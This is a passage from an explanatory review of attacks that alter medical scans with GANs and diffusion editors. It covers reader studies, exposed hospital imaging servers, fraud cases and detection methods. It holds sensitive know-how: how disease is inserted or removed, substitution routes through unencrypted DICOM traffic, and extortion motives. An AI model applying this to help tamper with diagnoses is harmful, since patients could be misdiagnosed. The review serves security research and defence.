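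| Image size | Alteration | Correct before alteration | Of those, misread afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,728 × 1,408 | Cancer removed | 44 of 74 | 42 (95.5%) |
| 1,728 × 1,408 | Cancer inserted | 319 of 364 | 209 (65.5%) |
| 1,024 × 832 | Cancer removed | 43 of 74 | 38 (88.4%) |
| 1,024 × 832 | Cancer inserted | 303 of 364 | 202 (66.7%) |

At the larger size, the alterations fooled the classifier on 251 of 363 images (69.1%). That figure mostly reflects the insertions, because there were seven times as many of them. At the smaller size, the combined rate was 69.4%.

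The classifier missed many real cancers, which may make insertion look like a weaker attack than it is. At the larger size, it found only 44 of the 74 real cancers, or 59.5%, which is slightly lower than the rate at which it reported cancer in images with an inserted tumour. Its tendency to label images "no cancer" would also have made removals easier.

The experiment also gave the GANs a considerable advantage. To speed up training, Zhou and colleagues started each discriminator as a copy of the diagnostic classifier with a new final layer. The generators were therefore trained against a network closely related to the one they later had to fool. An attacker without access to the hospital's classifier might do worse. Zhou and colleagues tested their GANs only on the classifier they had copied, whereas Mangaokar and colleagues tested Jekyll on a separately trained one.

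### Could radiologists learn to recognise the altered mammograms?

Zhou and colleagues showed the larger images to five breast-imaging radiologists and asked whether each one was real, fake or uncertain. They did not ask for a diagnosis. The radiologists first judged 436 images, half of them fake. They then studied 100 examples, each showing a real mammogram, its altered version and the difference between them, without any explanation. Finally, they judged 440 new images, again half fake.

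| Experience | Fakes recognised, before → after | Real images recognised, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% → 30% | 94% → 85% |
| 13 years | 51% → 65% | 65% → 49% |
| 12 years | 35% → 51% | 100% → 97% |
| 7 years | 71% → 70% | 94% → 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44% → 27% | 61% → 65% |

Only the radiologist with 12 years of experience clearly improved after the training. The one with 13 years caught more fakes but recognised correspondingly fewer real images, which suggests more suspicion rather than more skill. The least experienced radiologist got worse at spotting fakes. The five radiologists' average accuracy on the mixed sets was 64% both before and after the training.

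Zhou and colleagues are more hopeful about education than these averages suggest. They argue that false alarms do little harm compared with missing an attack. That may be true where attacks are common, but nearly all the images in a hospital are presumably genuine. If the radiologist with 13 years of experience failed to recognise half of them as real, the hospital would have a huge number of images to check. A course with explanations and feedback might work, even though 100 unexplained examples did not.

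Experience did not predict how well readers did. The best reader had seven years of experience, and three of the others had more. Taking longer did not reliably help either, as two of the slowest readers were among the least accurate.

Two of the radiologists also judged the smaller images. Before training, they were 77% and 61% accurate overall, compared with 61% and 58% on the larger images. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the larger fakes were harder to recognise, the opposite of what Becker and colleagues found. Two readers are too few to confirm this, and one of them caught more fakes at the larger size. But even Zhou's smaller images had four times as many pixels as Becker's larger ones, so higher resolution does not necessarily expose an altered image. It depends on whether the generator can produce convincing detail at that size.

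The study does not show how many of the altered mammograms would have led to a wrong diagnosis, because a radiologist may accept an image as real and still see no cancer in it, or doubt it and diagnose cancer anyway.

### Translating a whole image or inpainting one region

Mangaokar and colleagues argue that Jekyll's whole-image approach suits diseases that are hard to imitate by inpainting. Diabetic retinopathy scatters damage across the retina, so there is no single region to replace. Inpainting also needs a medically plausible location, while a translation model learns where the disease belongs. Changing the whole image can also add the signs that accompany a lump. Becker's CycleGAN could thicken the skin and increase breast density as well as add the lump itself, while an edit confined to the lump would leave out the other changes.

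Whole-image translation also needs less detailed training data. Jekyll learned from images with a disease label, whereas CT-GAN relied on radiologists' records of each nodule's location and size.

Inpainting is better suited to a compact disease in a large scan. CT-GAN generated a small cube of 32,768 values, covering a few centimetres of lung, and left the rest of the scan untouched at full resolution. Jekyll had to fit the patient's entire chest into 65,536 pixels, only twice as many values.

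Mangaokar and colleagues make CT-GAN sound more laborious and more limited than it is. They mention manual touch-ups, but Mirsky and colleagues describe a fully automatic process. Mangaokar and colleagues also say that CT-GAN edits a single slice from the middle of the scan, when it edits a three-dimensional block. They suggest that Jekyll could handle CT by translating one slice in the same way, but a 14 mm nodule normally appears on several neighbouring slices. If it appeared on only one, a radiologist scrolling through the scan would see it appear and vanish suddenly.

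The two approaches also leave different traces. Whole-image translation can leave faults anywhere in the picture, such as Becker's grid or the blurred text in Jekyll's X-rays. Inpainting confines them to one small area, where the most likely clue is a mismatch with the surrounding tissue. That area is easy to overlook in a scan of hundreds of slices, especially if the attack removed the signs of disease.

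Software may find such traces even when people don't. Zingarini and colleagues trained a detector on cubes from one of their three generators at a time, and it recognised cubes from the other two with at least 91% accuracy when they gave it the location to check. But the detector may have learned to recognise the rescaling and blending that all of the cubes went through before going back into the scan, rather than traces of the generators themselves.

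## What have diffusion models and text-guided editors changed?

An attacker no longer has to train a model for each disease. Jekyll and CT-GAN each learned specific changes from a purpose-built collection of scans, whereas a diffusion model can follow a written instruction. Several commercial image tools can now edit an X-ray this way. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists looking for fakes recognised only 34% of the X-rays that two commercial tools had altered to show a disease. There is much less evidence on how often such edits lead to a wrong diagnosis.

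### How a diffusion model edits a scan

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. During training, the developer mixes an image $x$ with random noise $n$:

$$x_t=\sqrt{a_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-a_t}\,n.$$

The number $a_t$ falls from nearly 1 (almost all image) to nearly 0 (almost all noise) as the step number $t$ rises. The model receives the noisy image, the step number and a text description, and estimates the noise. Training minimises the squared error of that estimate, $\hat n$:

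$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert n-\hat n(x_t,t,\text{text})\rVert^2\big].$$

To make a synthetic image, the trained model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time until a picture remains. A text description guides every step, because the model has learned which images go with which words.

Editing starts from a patient's scan instead. In the simplest method, the software adds a limited amount of noise to the scan, then removes it using a description that includes the disease. The noise hides some detail, which the model replaces with new detail that fits the description. Large structures such as the ribs remain visible through the noise, which keeps the result close to the original.

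The amount of noise therefore controls the same trade-off as Jekyll's weights. If there is too little, the model can't change the scan enough to show the disease, but too much makes it alter the anatomy that identifies the patient. If noise replaces the scan entirely, the output is a fully synthetic image. Posada and colleagues tested three methods on retinal scans and found that stronger edits preserved identity less well in all of them. The simplest method was the only one whose edits readers often took for a different eye. This makes sense because the identifying details in these scans are thin layers and small vessels, which noise easily hides.

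The other two methods have more information to guide the edit. One reuses the model's internal map of which parts of the image matched which words in the original description. The other trains on pairs of scans from the same patient.

Many text-guided editors also amplify the description's effect. At each step the model estimates the noise with the description and without it, then exaggerates the difference by a factor $s$:

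$$\hat n=\hat n_{\text{none}}+s\,(\hat n_{\text{text}}-\hat n_{\text{none}}).$$

If the estimate for one point is 0.10 without the description and 0.16 with it, then $s=2$ gives 0.22. A larger $s$ makes the disease more likely to appear but usually alters more of the original anatomy.

### Confining the edit to one region

Nothing in this process specifically protects the rest of the image. *An Interpretable Local Editing Model for Counterfactual Medical Image Generation* (2026) reports that earlier editors changed patients' apparent demographic attributes when they should have changed only the disease. Its remedy is to restrict the edit to a region, which many editors do with a mask. If $y$ is the edited image and $x$ the original, the final image is

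$$x_{\text{final}}=(1-A)\,x+A\,y,$$

where the mask $A$ is 1 inside the region, 0 outside it, and in between at the edge. Wherever $A$ is 0, the original pixel returns unchanged.

The X-ray editor by Afaq and Raza works out the mask from the written instruction and the scan. In the parts of the image that should have stayed the same, the mask cut the average error from 0.0190 to 0.0075, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Some error remained because the mask sometimes covered these parts too.

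Masks, like inpainting, are poorly suited to diffuse disease. Posada and colleagues did not use them because macular degeneration affects several layers across the retina.

### What an attacker no longer has to train

An attacker can now skip much of the training that Jekyll required. Cooke and colleagues built their editor, RoentMod, by combining two existing models without training either further. One was RoentGen, a chest X-ray generator that Stanford researchers made by training Stable Diffusion, a general text-to-image model, on X-rays. The other was an image-editing model built for everyday pictures. Together they edit an X-ray in under two seconds on a consumer graphics card.

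The user can ask for any disease by name, but the model may not be able to draw it. RoentMod added emphysema in 76% of attempts and lung nodules in 70%, well below its success rate for adding an enlarged heart.

RoentGen had to be trained on medical images. A commercial editor can be used without further training on medical images, because its developer has already trained it on an enormous range of pictures and text. Peng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?*, point out that such models may learn medical concepts during that training. However, the company controls the tool, which is a drawback for an attacker. Google's Nano Banana, which Peng and colleagues tested, watermarked every image it generated for them.

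Training data is also less of an obstacle than it was. Afaq and Raza trained their editor on matched pairs, which Jekyll didn't have, from a research collection that includes repeat X-rays of the same people. However, a patient's position and the exposure can change between visits, and a model may learn those differences along with the disease.

### MedForge-90K

MedForge-90K, the collection of real and edited scans by Chen and colleagues, has 95,276 images. Of these, 63,286 are altered, about half with a lesion added and half with one removed. The images are chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and retinal photographs covering 19 diseases, including pneumonia, rib fractures, brain tumours and glaucoma.

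Chen and colleagues made the altered images with ten editors, producing between 6,155 and 6,413 with each. Some of the editors are open models that anyone can run, and others are commercial products such as GPT-Image and Nano Banana. The main changes cover about 4% to 6% of an image on average, so they resemble CT-GAN's local edits more than Jekyll's redrawing of whole images.

Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model that takes both images and text, checked the edits for realism automatically by comparing them with the original images. It checked whether the disease had appeared or disappeared, whether the anatomy was plausible, and whether the rest of the image was unchanged. Chen and colleagues discarded edits that failed but don't report how many, so readers can't tell from the collection how often an attempt succeeds. It is also unclear whether the check covered all ten editors or only Nano Banana.

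MedForge-90K shows that ten available tools can produce edits like these in bulk. Doctors wrote the guidelines for spotting tampering, and an ophthalmologist helped to validate the dataset. But the paper reports no test in which doctors or diagnostic classifiers read the altered scans for disease, so it doesn't show that the edits would cause a misdiagnosis.

*Med-Banana* (2025) asked experts to rate medical edits from seven editors, including GPT-Image-2 and two versions of Nano Banana. The experts saw the original beside each edit and knew which disease the instruction specified, whereas a doctor in a hospital would have neither the original nor the instruction. The experts' ratings therefore measure how well the tools followed instructions.

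### Can radiologists recognise X-rays made by ChatGPT?

The reader study with the most press coverage used synthetic images. In *The Rise of Deepfake Medical Imaging*, Tordjman, Yuce and colleagues (2026) recruited 17 radiologists from 12 centres in six countries and used 264 X-rays in two sets. One set had 77 real X-rays of various parts of the body and 77 that ChatGPT generated with GPT-4o. The other had 55 real chest X-rays and 55 that RoentGen generated.

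The radiologists began with the ChatGPT set without knowing the purpose of the study. They rated the quality of each image and gave a diagnosis. When the researchers then asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, seven of the 17 (41%) said that some images were AI-generated. This figure measures how many readers became suspicious, not how many fakes each could identify. *AI-generated X-rays stump radiologists* (Blum, 2026) reports that 76% of the participants hadn't known that tools like ChatGPT could make realistic X-rays, which may be why so few suspected it.

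Once they knew about the fakes, the radiologists judged whether each image was real. They were right 74.8% of the time on the ChatGPT set and 70% of the time on the RoentGen set, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.07). Individual scores on the ChatGPT set ranged from 58% to 92%. The RSNA press release gives a range of 62% to 78% for individual scores on the RoentGen set, but this may be an error, because the paper's abstract gives the same numbers as the 95% confidence interval.

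Radiologists with more years of experience did no better than the others. Those who specialised in bones and joints did, perhaps because the most common sign of a fake was bone that looked too smooth. *Can Radiologists Identify Fake Radiographs Created with AI?* (Hall, 2026) quotes Tordjman as saying that one in five fakes went undetected. If that figure applies to the ChatGPT set, the radiologists' overall accuracy of 74.8% implies that they also called about 30% of the real X-rays fake.

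AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images* describes another study, in which Cronshaw and Williams made synthetic images with a version of Stable Diffusion adapted to radiology.

In both studies, the generator had to create the whole body as well as the disease, and an error anywhere could reveal that the image was fake. An attacker who starts from a real scan can keep most of the anatomy, so these results are only indirect evidence about translation attacks.

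### X-rays altered by commercial tools

Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches using findings from the reports of 320 patients with an enlarged heart, a collapsed lung, fluid around the lungs or pneumonia. Two commercial models, one from OpenAI's GPT family and one from Google's Gemini family, generated X-rays showing those findings. Each model did this once from text alone and once from text plus a normal X-ray of someone of the same sex and similar age. Wang and colleagues call all the results synthetic, but those that started from a normal X-ray are altered images.

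Four radiologists judged the 1,280 fakes and the 320 real X-rays one at a time. The table shows the share of fakes they recognised.

| Model | Made from text alone | Altered from a real X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 48.7% | 30.2% |
| Gemini | 63.5% | 37.8% |
| Both | 56.1% | 34.0% |

The radiologists wrongly called 7.6% of the real X-rays fake. The average of their success rates on real and fake images was about 74% when the fakes were made from text alone, almost the same as the 74.8% in the study by Tordjman and colleagues. It dropped to about 63% when the fakes were altered real scans. So starting from a real scan makes a fake harder to recognise, at least with these two models.

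Collapsed lungs were the easiest fakes to spot. Radiologists recognised 40% of GPT's altered versions and 43% of Gemini's. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models had trouble drawing the fine line at the edge of the collapsed lung.

The radiologists then saw each altered image they had missed next to a real X-ray and had to pick the fake. They were right 79% of the time for GPT's images and 84% for Gemini's. A guess would be right half the time, so if they guessed whenever they couldn't tell, they recognised about 58% and 69% of the fakes. The real X-ray in each pair came from a different patient with the same disease, so the test doesn't show how well a doctor would do with the victim's own earlier X-ray.

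The study also did not test diagnosis. The radiologists knew which disease each image was supposed to show and judged only whether it was real. Four out of five images were fake, which may have made the radiologists more suspicious than they would be at work. The study also did not test whether each altered X-ray still looked like it came from the same person as the normal X-ray it was made from.

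That last point may not matter much for some kinds of fraud. Wang and colleagues warn that a person could alter their own normal X-ray to support an insurance or disability claim. The person wouldn't need to break into a hospital's network, and the insurer might have no earlier X-ray to compare with the altered one.

### Can general AI models recognise the fakes?

Multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, are an obvious option when doctors can't tell whether an X-ray is fake. Tordjman and colleagues tested four of them on their X-rays. On the ChatGPT set, GPT-4o was right 85.1% of the time and GPT-5 82.5%, but Llama 4 Maverick was right only 59.1% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 56.5%. On the RoentGen set, the four models scored between 52% and 89%, and GPT-4o fell to 75.5%. No model detected every fake in either set.

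The two OpenAI models did best on images made by an OpenAI model. They may have recognised traces specific to that generator, in which case their scores are weak evidence of how well they would detect fakes from other tools.

Chen and colleagues tested newer models on altered scans and gave them written advice on what to look for. Gemini 3 Pro was 75% accurate at telling scans with added lesions from real ones, and 65% accurate for scans with lesions removed. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-Plus scored 57% and 56%, not much better than guessing. Detectors trained specifically on such edits did much better.

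The test may have understated Gemini 3 Pro's ability, because the same model helped choose the images. If its check removed the edits it flagged as wrong, the rest would be unusually hard for it to recognise. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may also do better.

### How diagnostic models respond to edited scans

Peng and colleagues found indirect evidence that a general-purpose image tool can depict disease in a way that diagnostic classifiers recognise. They trained a pneumonia classifier only on chest X-rays generated by Nano Banana, then tested it on 14,863 real ones. Its AUC was 0.877, compared with 0.908 for a classifier trained on the same number of real X-rays, a difference that was not statistically significant. The generated pneumonia must therefore have shared features useful for classification with the real disease.

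They also used Nano Banana to edit real images and tested existing medical models on the results. Adding a small calcified granuloma, usually a harmless scar, to 100 normal chest X-rays lowered the average probability of "normal" from 0.754 to 0.721. On retinal photographs, they added a pattern that occurs when deeper blood vessels show through the retina. In eyes with central serous chorioretinopathy, a build-up of fluid under the retina, this cut the model's average confidence in the correct diagnosis from 0.996 to 0.822. A clinical expert rated the edited retinal images 4.21 out of 5 for plausibility on average.

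These effects are modest, but the edits were not meant to inject disease. The researchers tested whether irrelevant changes would affect the models' predictions, so small shifts indicate robustness. The experiments by Cooke and colleagues are closer to a test of an attack, because they added the diseases that the classifiers were meant to detect, and the predicted probabilities rose. No one appears to have used a commercial editor to inject a disease and then counted how many doctors and classifiers reported it.

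General-purpose tools also make mistakes that a specialist can see. An expert rated Nano Banana's CT images of normal kidneys 4.92 out of 5 for plausibility, but rated its images of kidneys with a stone only 3.40. The stones were often too round. Its Doppler ultrasound images, which show an artery and the speed of the blood in it, scored 3.47. Each part looked reasonable, but the narrowing of the artery often didn't match the blood flow shown beside it. A single chest X-ray gives a doctor fewer measurements to check against each other.

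## Could an attacker do this in a working hospital?

Parts of the attack are feasible, but there appears to be no public record of anyone carrying it out on a live diagnostic system. An attacker needs a convincing altered image and a way to substitute it for the real one before a doctor or classifier reads it. The reader studies tested only the images. The best evidence on substitution comes from an authorised test on one hospital's network and from surveys that found thousands of imaging servers open to the internet. In the clearest documented fraud with falsified X-rays, the culprit already controlled the images and reused them.

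### A test on one hospital's network

Mirsky and colleagues tested the substitution step in a hospital's radiology department, with the hospital's permission. They gained access to the traffic leaving a CT scanner, then scanned a medical dummy to avoid interfering with a real patient's diagnosis. The scanner's workstation sent the scan across the network twice, once without encryption to an internal viewing service and once to the PACS over a connection that should have encrypted it. The researchers could read both copies. Within ten minutes they had also collected the usernames and passwords of more than 27 staff members.

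*Medical Device Image Tampering* (2019), a briefing from the US Department of Health and Human Services, includes the response of the company that supplied the hospital's imaging software. The company, which had more than 2,000 installations worldwide, said that hospitals using its software did not turn on encryption because "it is not common practice", and that some of its systems could not encrypt.

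The test is strong evidence that someone could have tampered with scans at that hospital. It is weaker evidence about hospitals in 2026, because it covered one site before 2019 and the researchers had to enter the department in person. No single experiment has shown an intercepted scan leading to a wrong diagnosis, because the radiologists who misread CT-GAN's scans received them directly from the researchers.

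### Imaging servers on the open internet

An attacker does not have to enter the building if the hospital's imaging server accepts connections from anywhere. Mirsky and colleagues found 1,849 DICOM servers on the internet in a quick search for their 2019 paper, and recent counts are about twice as high.

In *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare*, Huq and Alves counted 3,627 DICOM servers in more than 100 countries in November and December 2025, a third of them in the United States. They used a search engine that indexes internet-connected devices and did not contact the servers. Only five servers used the network port reserved for encrypted DICOM traffic, though others may encrypt on a different port. Huq and Alves work for Trend Micro, which sells security products to hospitals.

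Yaben, Elzer and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Really My X-Ray?*, ran their own scan in January 2026 and took more care to exclude false hits. They found 6,646 addresses that seemed to offer a DICOM service, then discarded 2,625 of them (39%) as honeypots, which are decoys that security researchers set up to attract attackers and record what they do, or other noise. Of the remaining 4,021 servers, 3,979 accepted a connection without asking for a login, and none of those used encryption. An attacker could remotely exploit known flaws in 1,551 of them.

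The Trend Micro count may still include some decoys. It lists 526 servers as running a program called OsiriX. That program is not among the products that Yaben and colleagues identified, but they did learn of 147 decoys that imitate it.

Even the more careful figure does not mean that 3,979 hospitals are open to a translation attack. Yaben and colleagues could link only five addresses to hospitals and several more to clinics, although their method would miss many such links. About half of the servers had become unreachable by April. For ethical reasons, the researchers checked only whether a server would accept a connection and answer a simple test message. They did not try to read or change any images.

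Researchers installed six imaging products in their own laboratory. In each product's basic set-up, anyone who could connect could use every DICOM operation, including storing new images. Many imaging servers on the internet may therefore accept a false image, but nobody has counted how many would.

Yaben and colleagues ran two decoys of such servers for 324 days to see what attackers would do. They recorded 15 attempts to list patient records in bulk, 12 of them from one academic institution that describes its scans as harmless. No one tried to download an image. The researchers suspect that more capable intruders recognised the decoys and left. The decoys imitated only part of the DICOM protocol, and the researchers report nothing about attempts to upload images, so the study is not evidence for or against tampering.

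An attacker with access to an open server must also replace the right patient's image before anyone reads it. In the Turkish emergency department, fooling the software would have required doing this within about four minutes. An attacker has more time to alter old scans in an archive, but those changes have less influence because doctors have already made their diagnoses.

### What intruders have done so far

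Criminals often break into healthcare networks. Keen (2026), in *Radiology vs. ransomware*, cites FBI figures of 460 ransomware attacks and 182 data breaches at US healthcare organisations in 2025, more than in any other critical infrastructure sector. Those figures cover entire organisations, and Po-Hao Chen, who chairs the security committee of the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine, told Keen that no data have been published on successful attacks against hospital radiology departments. Chen also said that such attacks had increased exponentially since 2000, which suggests that they do occur but that statistics on them are lacking.

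News outlets have reported intrusions at individual imaging providers. At Radiology Associates of Richmond, a practice in Virginia, a breach in April 2024 exposed the personal information of 1.4 million people, according to SecurityWeek's Ionut Arghire. A second intrusion there in July 2025 affected about 266,000, according to the security news site teiss. That same month, someone had access to an employee's email account at a North Carolina radiology group for almost three weeks. AuntMinnie's *Triad Radiology data breach affects more than 11K patients* gives the number affected as 11,011.

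All of these incidents exposed information, and none is known to have involved changed scans. Vital Imaging's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) describes another such intrusion at the Miami company. The company noticed unauthorised activity on its network in February 2025 and later determined that someone had taken files. By February 2026 it had finished identifying whose information was in them. It had received no reports of misuse.

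Other attackers have shut systems down. *AAPM working group on cybersecurity report 438*, from the American Association of Physicists in Medicine, describes attacks on a radiotherapy supplier's cloud storage that affected more than 40 healthcare systems. One of them, Yale New Haven Health, could not treat over 200 cancer patients for more than a week. In 2020, ransomware at a hospital linked to the Cleveland Clinic's imaging institute forced radiology staff to work on paper.

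These cases make it plausible that an outsider could reach a hospital's images, although replacing a scan would take much more access than getting into an email account or a billing file. They also suggest that criminals have found easier ways to profit. But the record is biased towards attacks that people notice. Ransomware attackers have to reveal the attack to demand a ransom, whereas the result of a successful translation attack would look like an ordinary diagnosis.

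### Who would gain, and who already has the image

Of the motives for an attack, insurance fraud requires the least access, because a patient can submit their own altered scan, or a clinic can alter the X-rays it takes, without breaking in. Mirsky and colleagues add that the payout could be large and that the fraud would not physically harm anyone else. They also expect that a fraudster who needed to tamper with stored scans would find it much easier at a small clinic than at a hospital.

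The Straits Times' *Fake X-rays created by AI fool radiologists* quotes Tordjman's warning that a fabricated fracture could also support a fraudulent lawsuit. Tordjman did not cite an example of this happening.

In research, the person with the strongest motive to alter images may also own the data. A scientist or company could change images to make a treatment appear to work, and would have months to do it. Someone sabotaging a competitor's study would need access to the competitor's files, but would not have to act in the few minutes between a scan and its diagnosis.

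Harming a particular person is much harder for an outsider. Mirsky and colleagues imagine an attacker who adds cancer to a political candidate's scan so that the candidate withdraws from an election. They also list murder, which an attacker could attempt by hiding a disease that needs treatment. In either case, the attacker must find out when and where the victim will have a scan and alter it before the doctor reads it. An imaging department employee might be able to do this without breaking in. Mirsky and colleagues cite a report that attributed 56% of cyberattacks on healthcare to insiders, though the figure is more than seven years old and covers every kind of attack.

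Extortion suits an outsider better. The attacker changes a few scans, from any patients, then demands payment for revealing which ones. The threat may work even if most of the alterations are poor, because the hospital would have to check every scan the attacker could have reached. An attacker who had changed only one or two could claim to have changed hundreds. Ransomware groups already break into hospitals and negotiate payment, so extortion would be a smaller step for them than an attack on a chosen patient.

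### Frauds on record

The US Department of Justice describes a healthcare fraud case that involved falsified X-ray images. O'Lear, who ran a portable X-ray company, received a 15-year prison sentence. He billed for X-rays on days when no visit took place, and for several views when his company had taken only one. When an insurer that managed Medicaid claims audited the company, he created false order forms and radiology reports to cover up the scheme. He also supplied false X-rays, repeatedly presenting the same image as different images of one patient and even as images of different patients.

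This is the insider that Mangaokar and colleagues had in mind, but he didn't need a generative model until someone compared the pictures. Dentists may do the same thing more widely. Becker's Dental's *How AI is being used to stop dental insurance fraud* reports that Pearl, which sells software for checking dental claims, has by its own count found thousands of cases of dentists billing insurers with repeated X-rays or other images. Dentistry Today notes that the X-rays were unaltered both in the examples Pearl provided and in a separate fraud case against a dentist who had performed more than 1,000 crown procedures a year.

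People have begun to use AI to fake medical evidence, but the reports do not show that anyone has faked a scan. The OECD keeps a database of AI incidents with machine-written summaries of news stories. OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Injury Used in Attempted Nail Salon Fraud in South Korea* (2026) describes a customer who used ChatGPT to alter photos and medical documents, then tried unsuccessfully to get money for an injury that hadn't happened. In OECD's *Man Uses AI to Forge Medical Documents for Restaurant Extortion in Shanghai* (2026), a man claimed to have food poisoning and obtained 2,500 yuan from two restaurants before the police arrested him. His forgeries included images, but the summary does not describe what they showed.

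Evidence from insurers is mixed. eWeek's *UK Insurers Face AI-Doctored Claims as Aviva Fraud Hits £233M* (2026) reports that fraudsters are using AI to fake car accident scenes and exaggerate damage. The £233 million includes all the suspect claims that the insurer Aviva detected in 2025, not just those involving AI. In the United States, RecentlyHeard's *AI-powered Healthcare Fraud Has Insurers On Their Toes* quotes a spokesperson for UPMC, a large hospital and insurance group, who said it had not seen a significant number of AI-generated fraud attempts. Pennsylvania's Medicaid agency said the same. Another insurer, Highmark, is nevertheless adding a tool that looks for anomalies in medical images.

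A fraudulent scan that nobody questioned would not appear in any of these reports. Still, if altered scans were a common way to cheat insurers, some would probably have been discovered by now, as the repeated X-rays were.

### Is there an easier way to do the same harm?

Someone who can replace a scan in a PACS may also be able to change the written report or swap two patients' files. Neither requires a generative model, and many doctors outside radiology act on the report without studying the image. It is therefore reasonable to ask why an attacker would bother with image translation.

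Image translation helps an attacker by deceiving the radiologist who writes the report. If the attacker edits the report afterwards instead, it contradicts the image, and the radiologist may notice when the patient's doctor calls to discuss it. Swapping in another patient's image changes the anatomy shown. If the translated image is convincing, the radiologist writes the false report in good faith and will defend it later.

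How much that advantage matters depends on the motive. It matters more in a plot against a candidate whose diagnosis several specialists will examine than in a billing fraud, where O'Lear's repeated images worked until the auditors compared them. But if insurers routinely search for duplicates, as Pearl's customers do, repeated images become riskier and altered ones more attractive. Altering an image has also become much easier since 2019, which weakens the claim that translation is too much trouble.

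### Would other tests expose the false diagnosis?

Doctors rarely rely on one image. Besides the biopsy that the physician Christian Dameff mentioned, an earlier scan may show that a tumour could not have grown so fast. A repeat scan may not show the tumour, and the patient's symptoms may not fit the diagnosis. These checks make it unlikely that a cancer injected into a scan would lead to months of chemotherapy.

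Mirsky and colleagues reply that the attacker may succeed long before then. For example, a candidate may withdraw from an election after hearing the word "cancer". Even if doctors decide against surgery, the patient may need repeated scans to see whether the tumour is growing, and will live with the uncertainty in the meantime. Some conditions also require treatment before there is time for other tests, and some injuries, such as a torn meniscus in the knee, may not show up on other tests. A biopsy would correct the diagnosis, but it is invasive and carries risks.

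Comparing a scan with earlier ones is also less reliable if the earlier scans are in the same PACS, because an attacker with enough access could alter them too. A repeat scan at a different hospital would be a better check, since the attacker would have to break into a second network.

Disease removal is more worrying, because a clear scan gives nobody a reason to order these checks. Symptoms might eventually bring the patient back, but an early lung cancer often has none. An older scan that showed the tumour would expose the change, but a patient having their first scan would not have one.

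A fraud in Maryland shows that a wrong reading can kill a patient before anyone corrects it. Rafael Chikvashvili's company took portable X-rays, mainly for clients such as nursing homes. According to AuntMinnie's *Md. x-ray provider sentenced to 10 years for fraud*, the company billed for X-rays that no radiologist had reviewed. *X-Ray Co. Owner Gets 10 Years For $8M Fraud, 2 Deaths* (Salvatore, 2016) reports that amateurs had analysed them and that their mistakes led to two patients' deaths. The scheme did not depend on altered images, but an X-ray that an attacker has made look healthy can have the same result for the patient as one that an unqualified person misreads.

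The sceptic's objections therefore apply best to an outsider who injects disease into strangers' scans for money, since there are easier crimes and the victims' doctors would probably discover the error. They apply much less to an insurance claimant who alters their own scan, or to an attacker who hides a disease in one chosen person's scan.

### When software reads the scan first

Automation would remove some of the checks that the sceptic relies on. Software that diagnoses alone cannot take into account that a patient with a clear chest X-ray is coughing blood unless somebody enters that information. It may also process an image with a blurred label or a strange texture that would make a radiologist suspicious. US rules already let software diagnose alone in screening for diabetic eye disease. If an attacker erased the signs of retinopathy from a patient's image, the patient might go home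 until the next appointment.

Triage software, which sets the order in which a radiologist sees scans, poses a more limited risk. A convincing altered image will deceive the radiologist wherever it is in the queue. An unconvincing one may fool only the software, but the scan could then wait behind dozens of others, the same delay a perturbation could cause.

The size of these risks depends on what share of scans software clears or ranks before a doctor looks at them, which remains unclear. More automation would not necessarily make image translation the attacker's best choice. If no doctor will look at the scan, the disease doesn't need to look real, so an adversarial perturbation may be enough.

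## Can software detect altered images?

Software can detect many altered and synthetic images, and in tests it often does better than doctors. But most of those tests use fake and genuine images much like the ones the detector was trained on. A detector is more likely to miss fakes from an unfamiliar generator, and it can wrongly flag so many genuine images from another hospital that it is useless there. Altered images are presumably very rare, so if a hospital ran even a good detector on every image, most of the images it flagged would be genuine.

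### What gives a fake away

Colour can help software detect an altered retinal photograph. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, and in a genuine photograph the three are related in regular ways. Mangaokar and colleagues explain that GAN training doesn't specifically require the generator to reproduce those relationships. Inconsistencies may therefore appear when software converts the picture to a format that separates brightness from colour. This doesn't help with X-rays and CT scans, which are grey.

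Genuine scans also have a fine grain that comes from the machine, and a generator may imitate it badly. To isolate the grain, a detector has to strip out most of the anatomy. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CTForensics*, describe a detector for CT slices that does this partly by comparing each pixel with its neighbours:

$$y(p_0)=\sum_i w_i\,\big(x(p_i)-x(p_0)\big).$$

Here $x(p_0)$ is the brightness of a pixel, $x(p_i)$ is the brightness of a neighbour, and training sets the weights $w_i$. In an evenly grey area every difference is 0, so the output is 0 whether the area is bright or dark, which leaves only edges and grain in the output.

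Other traces come from the way a generator builds an image. The grid that exposed Becker's larger mammograms was visible, but fainter patterns appear in an image's frequency spectrum, which separates broad shapes from fine repeating detail. The spectrum of a genuine CT slice fades smoothly from broad to fine, while the CTForensics study found streaks and uneven patches in the spectra of generated slices. These patterns differed between generators, which helps explain why a detector trained on one generator's fakes can miss another's.

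A detector can also reconstruct a scan and measure the error. Back-in-Time Diffusion, which Mirsky helped to develop after CT-GAN, applies a single noise-removal step of a diffusion model to a scan and measures how much the result differs from the original. Areas with an unusual error are suspicious. The method doesn't need labelled fakes to learn from, which helps when the attacker's generator is unknown. However, Pontorno, Guarnera and colleagues (2026) report in *HexMIL* that it works well on injected disease but struggles with removals, because the filled-in region is statistically close to healthy tissue.

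Finally, the anatomy may be wrong. The guideline that doctors wrote for MedForge-90K, Chen and colleagues' collection of edited scans, includes checks on whether retinal blood vessels are continuous, whether the folds of the brain are symmetrical, and whether a disease has the expected effects on its surroundings. A large brain tumour normally pushes nearby tissue aside or makes it swell, so one in undisturbed tissue is suspect. Such clues don't depend on fine pixel detail, so they should survive compression better than grain does, but a good translation leaves fewer of them.

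### The first tests, on Jekyll's images

Mangaokar and colleagues tried two detectors on Jekyll's images. One was MesoNet, an existing network that they trained on both genuine images and Jekyll's fakes. It correctly classified 99.4% of a test set of 443 genuine and 375 translated X-rays, and 98.1% of a set of retinal photographs.

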